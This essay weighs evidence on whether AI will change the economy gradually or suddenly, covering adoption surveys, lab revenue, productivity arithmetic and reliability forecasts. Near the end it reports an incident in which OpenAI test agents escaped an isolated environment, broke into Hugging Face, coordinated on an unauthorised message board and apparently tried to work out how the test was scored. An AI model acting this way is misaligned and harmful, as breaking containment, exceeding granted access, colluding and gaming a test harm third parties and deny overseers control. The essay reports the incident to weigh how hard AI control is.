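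In one forum post, the slogan "nothing ever happens" means that people who follow AI closely overestimate how much any event will change the world before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives. Life could then feel normal to most people until it suddenly didn't. In a reply, another person took the slogan to mean that nothing happens "relative to baseline trends", which fits a gradual transition better than a sudden one. But this reading turns the slogan into the trend default, and its prediction depends on the baseline. Economic growth of 2% a year implies a slightly richer world, while the growth of AI capability may imply an upheaval within a decade or so.

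### How much people use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives newer figures of 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% around the end of September 2026.

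If adoption follows a logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year. Among American businesses, it rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in just under eleven months, which is about 65% a year. At that rate, half of them would use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by the spring of 2033. Two readings are a thin basis for a projection, but this one suggests that adoption will take years rather than decades.

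Large firms are further ahead. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, based on the Bureau's October release. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of the Bureau's data appeared to show adoption slowing at large companies. The Bureau broadened its question two months later, so the older figures aren't comparable with the new ones. Willison's chart of the new series rises steadily from February 2026.

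The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%, but point out that generative AI use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

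Business surveys suggest that use is often shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and found that 69% of firms used AI but executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 past participants in the bank's small-business programme. The share using AI had risen from 56% in 2024 to 86%, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. These respondents are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most business owners, so the gap between 86% and 15% is more informative than the 86% alone.

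Some observers think people are adopting generative AI the way they usually adopt new technology. Lee Vinsel told a historians' conference in November 2026 that they were doing so "in the most normal way imaginable", according to *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026).

### What businesses have gained

Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reports that 37% of the 1,719 respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey, from 97 countries, said AI contributed to operating profit. McKinsey found no increase in that share from the year before.

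The executives were describing the previous three years, and for most of that time AI could not work on a task for several hours, so their answers are a poor guide to the effects of the newest systems. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

Software shows what can happen when AI speeds up only part of a job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of software by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. Suppose that coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest of the work on a release, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, takes as long as before. For releases to rise by 30%, coding must have taken up about 36% of the time:

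new time per release = 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77, and 1 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.3

In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56% (1 ÷ 0.64). The 36% is only illustrative, because the measure of coding activity doesn't measure speed. But the example shows how a large benchmark gain can produce a small gain in output. The limit would disappear if AI learned to do the remaining 64%.

### Signs of faster change

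The AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than these surveys suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters reported that Anthropic's exceeded $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and Axios reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion in late September. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but if they are right, revenue more than quadrupled in nine months, to about $135 billion a year. That is roughly 0.4% of American output, although many of the customers are abroad.

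Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than a test score because customers have chosen to pay, but it measures what they spend rather than what they gain. Its growth is also difficult to reconcile with the mixed position. If revenue quadrupled every year for three more years, it would equal more than a quarter of today's American output. Anyone who expects the economy to look much the same in 2030 is therefore predicting that revenue growth will slow soon. It may well slow, but they can't apply the trend default to revenue as they do to capability.

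Evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of workers, but found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap is hard to attribute to AI alone, because many of the most exposed jobs are in software, where companies may have cut hiring for other reasons.

If AI does reduce employment, firms may start by not filling vacancies, which affects people looking for their first job more than established staff. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that, among small firms responding to AI, deciding not to hire was roughly four times as common as laying someone off. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners using AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, and only 6% had cut staff. But an owner who decided not to hire because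 of AI could also truthfully report no change in workforce size.

### Why a slow total can hide a fast part

Steam power took a long time to raise Britain's productivity. An article published by the International Monetary Fund (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to have much effect on overall productivity.

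The same thing can happen with exponential growth. Suppose AI accounts for one unit of a 1,000-unit economy and triples every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year.

| Year | AI | Everything else | Growth of the whole economy that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | |
| 1 | 3 | 1,019 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 9 | 1,039 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 27 | 1,060 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 81 | 1,081 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 243 | 1,103 | 15.8% |

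An observer who looked only at the total would see ordinary growth for the first two years, although AI was tripling throughout. Economic statistics over the next year or two would therefore fit both a slow transition and the start of a fast one, so they are weak evidence for either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes this point when it grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that AI must therefore be like earlier technologies. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035.

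The table assumes that AI's share of the economy keeps rising. That may not happen because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the price of a task usually falls sharply once a machine can do it. If each year the amount of AI work triples but its price falls by two-thirds, spending on AI stays at about 0.1% of the economy, and AI keeps adding about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. For growth to rise sharply, AI has to keep moving into tasks that people still pay a lot for.

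The economist Paul Krugman accepts electrification as a good comparison for AI but thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technologies, and the boom that came from information technology in the 1990s ended disappointingly early. Like information technology, AI could bring a real rise in productivity that fades before it changes much.

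### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Estimates of AI's economic effect often start from the tasks it can do today. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automating them would be worth the cost in 23% of those cases. It would save 30% of the labour cost, and since labour is half the total cost, that means a total saving of 15%, equivalent to a productivity gain of about 17.6%:

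0.20 × 0.23 × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%

Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for a technology that is like today's language models but better. But he thinks AI will probably learn to do many tasks it can't do at all now, as it did after 2016. People had made the same mistake before. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers could do only what a programmer could specify as rules, and deep learning proved them wrong within a decade. Later, economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, shortly before it began producing text and images.

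The size of the effect depends heavily on the inputs. If AI could affect 60% of tasks, automation was profitable for 60% of those tasks, and it saved 60% of their labour cost, the same formula would give a gain of about 15%, or roughly 1.4% a year for ten years. That would be an exceptional decade for a rich country, but far below explosive growth of 30% a year. The formula also leaves out the possibility that AI could do the research and build the equipment that produce more AI, which is the usual reason for expecting faster growth.

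Erdil's criticism is strong against anyone who treats 0.7% as a neutral default, because that figure is based on the assumption that AI will gain no important new abilities in ten years. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that AI will become far more advanced and expect the delay to come from products and organisations.

### The burden of proof at each step

Narayanan and Kapoor describe "a long causal chain" between growing capability and its effects on society. Narayanan's slides, which share the title of their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage its own measure: benchmarks for methods, controlled trials with professionals for whether a product helps them, surveys for adoption, and economic statistics for the wider effects. Because these measures have changed in different ways, a forecaster can reasonably use a different default for each.

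The burden of proof about capability is now mostly on people who expect a stall. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that critics could once fairly assume AI was unable to do a task until shown otherwise, but no longer can. Companies can record people doing almost any job and train a model on the recordings. The past five years support the argument for tasks that a computer can score. The case is weaker for work that depends on judgment or knowledge specific to one workplace, since nobody has comparable measurements.

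Turning a capable model into a dependable product is harder. A test score can be a poor guide to job performance, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge that lawyers can look up, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model could practise law. Customers also usually need a success rate above 50%. If β in METR's formula is 0.6, a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours has a 99% time horizon of only about 70 seconds.

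That gap is a factor of about 2,100, or 11 doublings. If the time horizon doubled every four months, 99% reliability on 40-hour tasks would follow in under four years. METR's formula is only a rough guide so far from the 50% mark, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Still, if capability stays on trend, unreliability by itself would delay practical use by years rather than decades. A forecast that practical use will take decades therefore has to rely mainly on organisations changing slowly.

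On this question the historical evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor, and anyone who predicts a sudden transformation of the whole economy needs strong evidence. Before AI can transform an industry, people have to redesign the work, and regulators, insurers and professional bodies may have to approve the changes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. New firms built around AI could avoid some of these delays by competing with old firms instead of waiting for them to reform, but not in fields where the law decides who may do the work.

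Society as a whole has no measured growth rate to extrapolate. For a question such as whether a government will pay a basic income by 2030, the status quo is a sensible starting point, and the trend in AI time horizons should change the estimate only a little.

### Which height on the graph matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object to inferring consequences from charts of AI progress. On the book's website, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that extending a steady line for another year or two often works. But people usually want to know what will happen when the line reaches a certain height, and nobody knows which height matters. Researchers can project how well a model will predict text, for example, but they have to run it to find out how well it will play chess.

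This objection is equally serious for forecasts that AI will become dangerous at a particular time horizon and for confidence that the next few doublings will be harmless. It favours neither default about consequences, and it doesn't weaken the case for expecting the measurements themselves to stay on trend.

An attack in July 2026 showed that growing AI capability can have unexpected consequences. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents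 were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The break-in and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, contributed to a wave of public alarm in September. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one such wave a year since 2023 and thinks that panic about rogue machines and utopian hype both mislead people about AI. The fact that past alarms faded is a good reason not to base forecasts on the public mood, but it doesn't make the July attack less informative.

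The attack counts against one part of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it, and that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard. Yet these agents caused harm during a test rather than through adoption by businesses, and one of the best-funded developers had failed to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the failure was in the surrounding safeguards, which people can strengthen, and that a break-in at one company is far from a catastrophe. Both replies are reasonable, but the incident is evidence that control is harder than they supposed.

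Forecasts of economic change and of accidents need different amounts of evidence, because AI can transform the economy only if thousands of organisations find uses for it, whereas a serious accident may take only one developer's mistake. Slow adoption suggests that economic change will be gradual, but it is weak evidence that accidents will be rare.

AI research can also skip the slow steps. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, argues that its key assumption is that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is widely deployed. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without first persuading customers to adopt it. METR's finding that AI had probably sped up progress at Anthropic suggests this is already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research would still run into limits outside the laboratory, such as the time it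 takes to test a drug on people. But they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".
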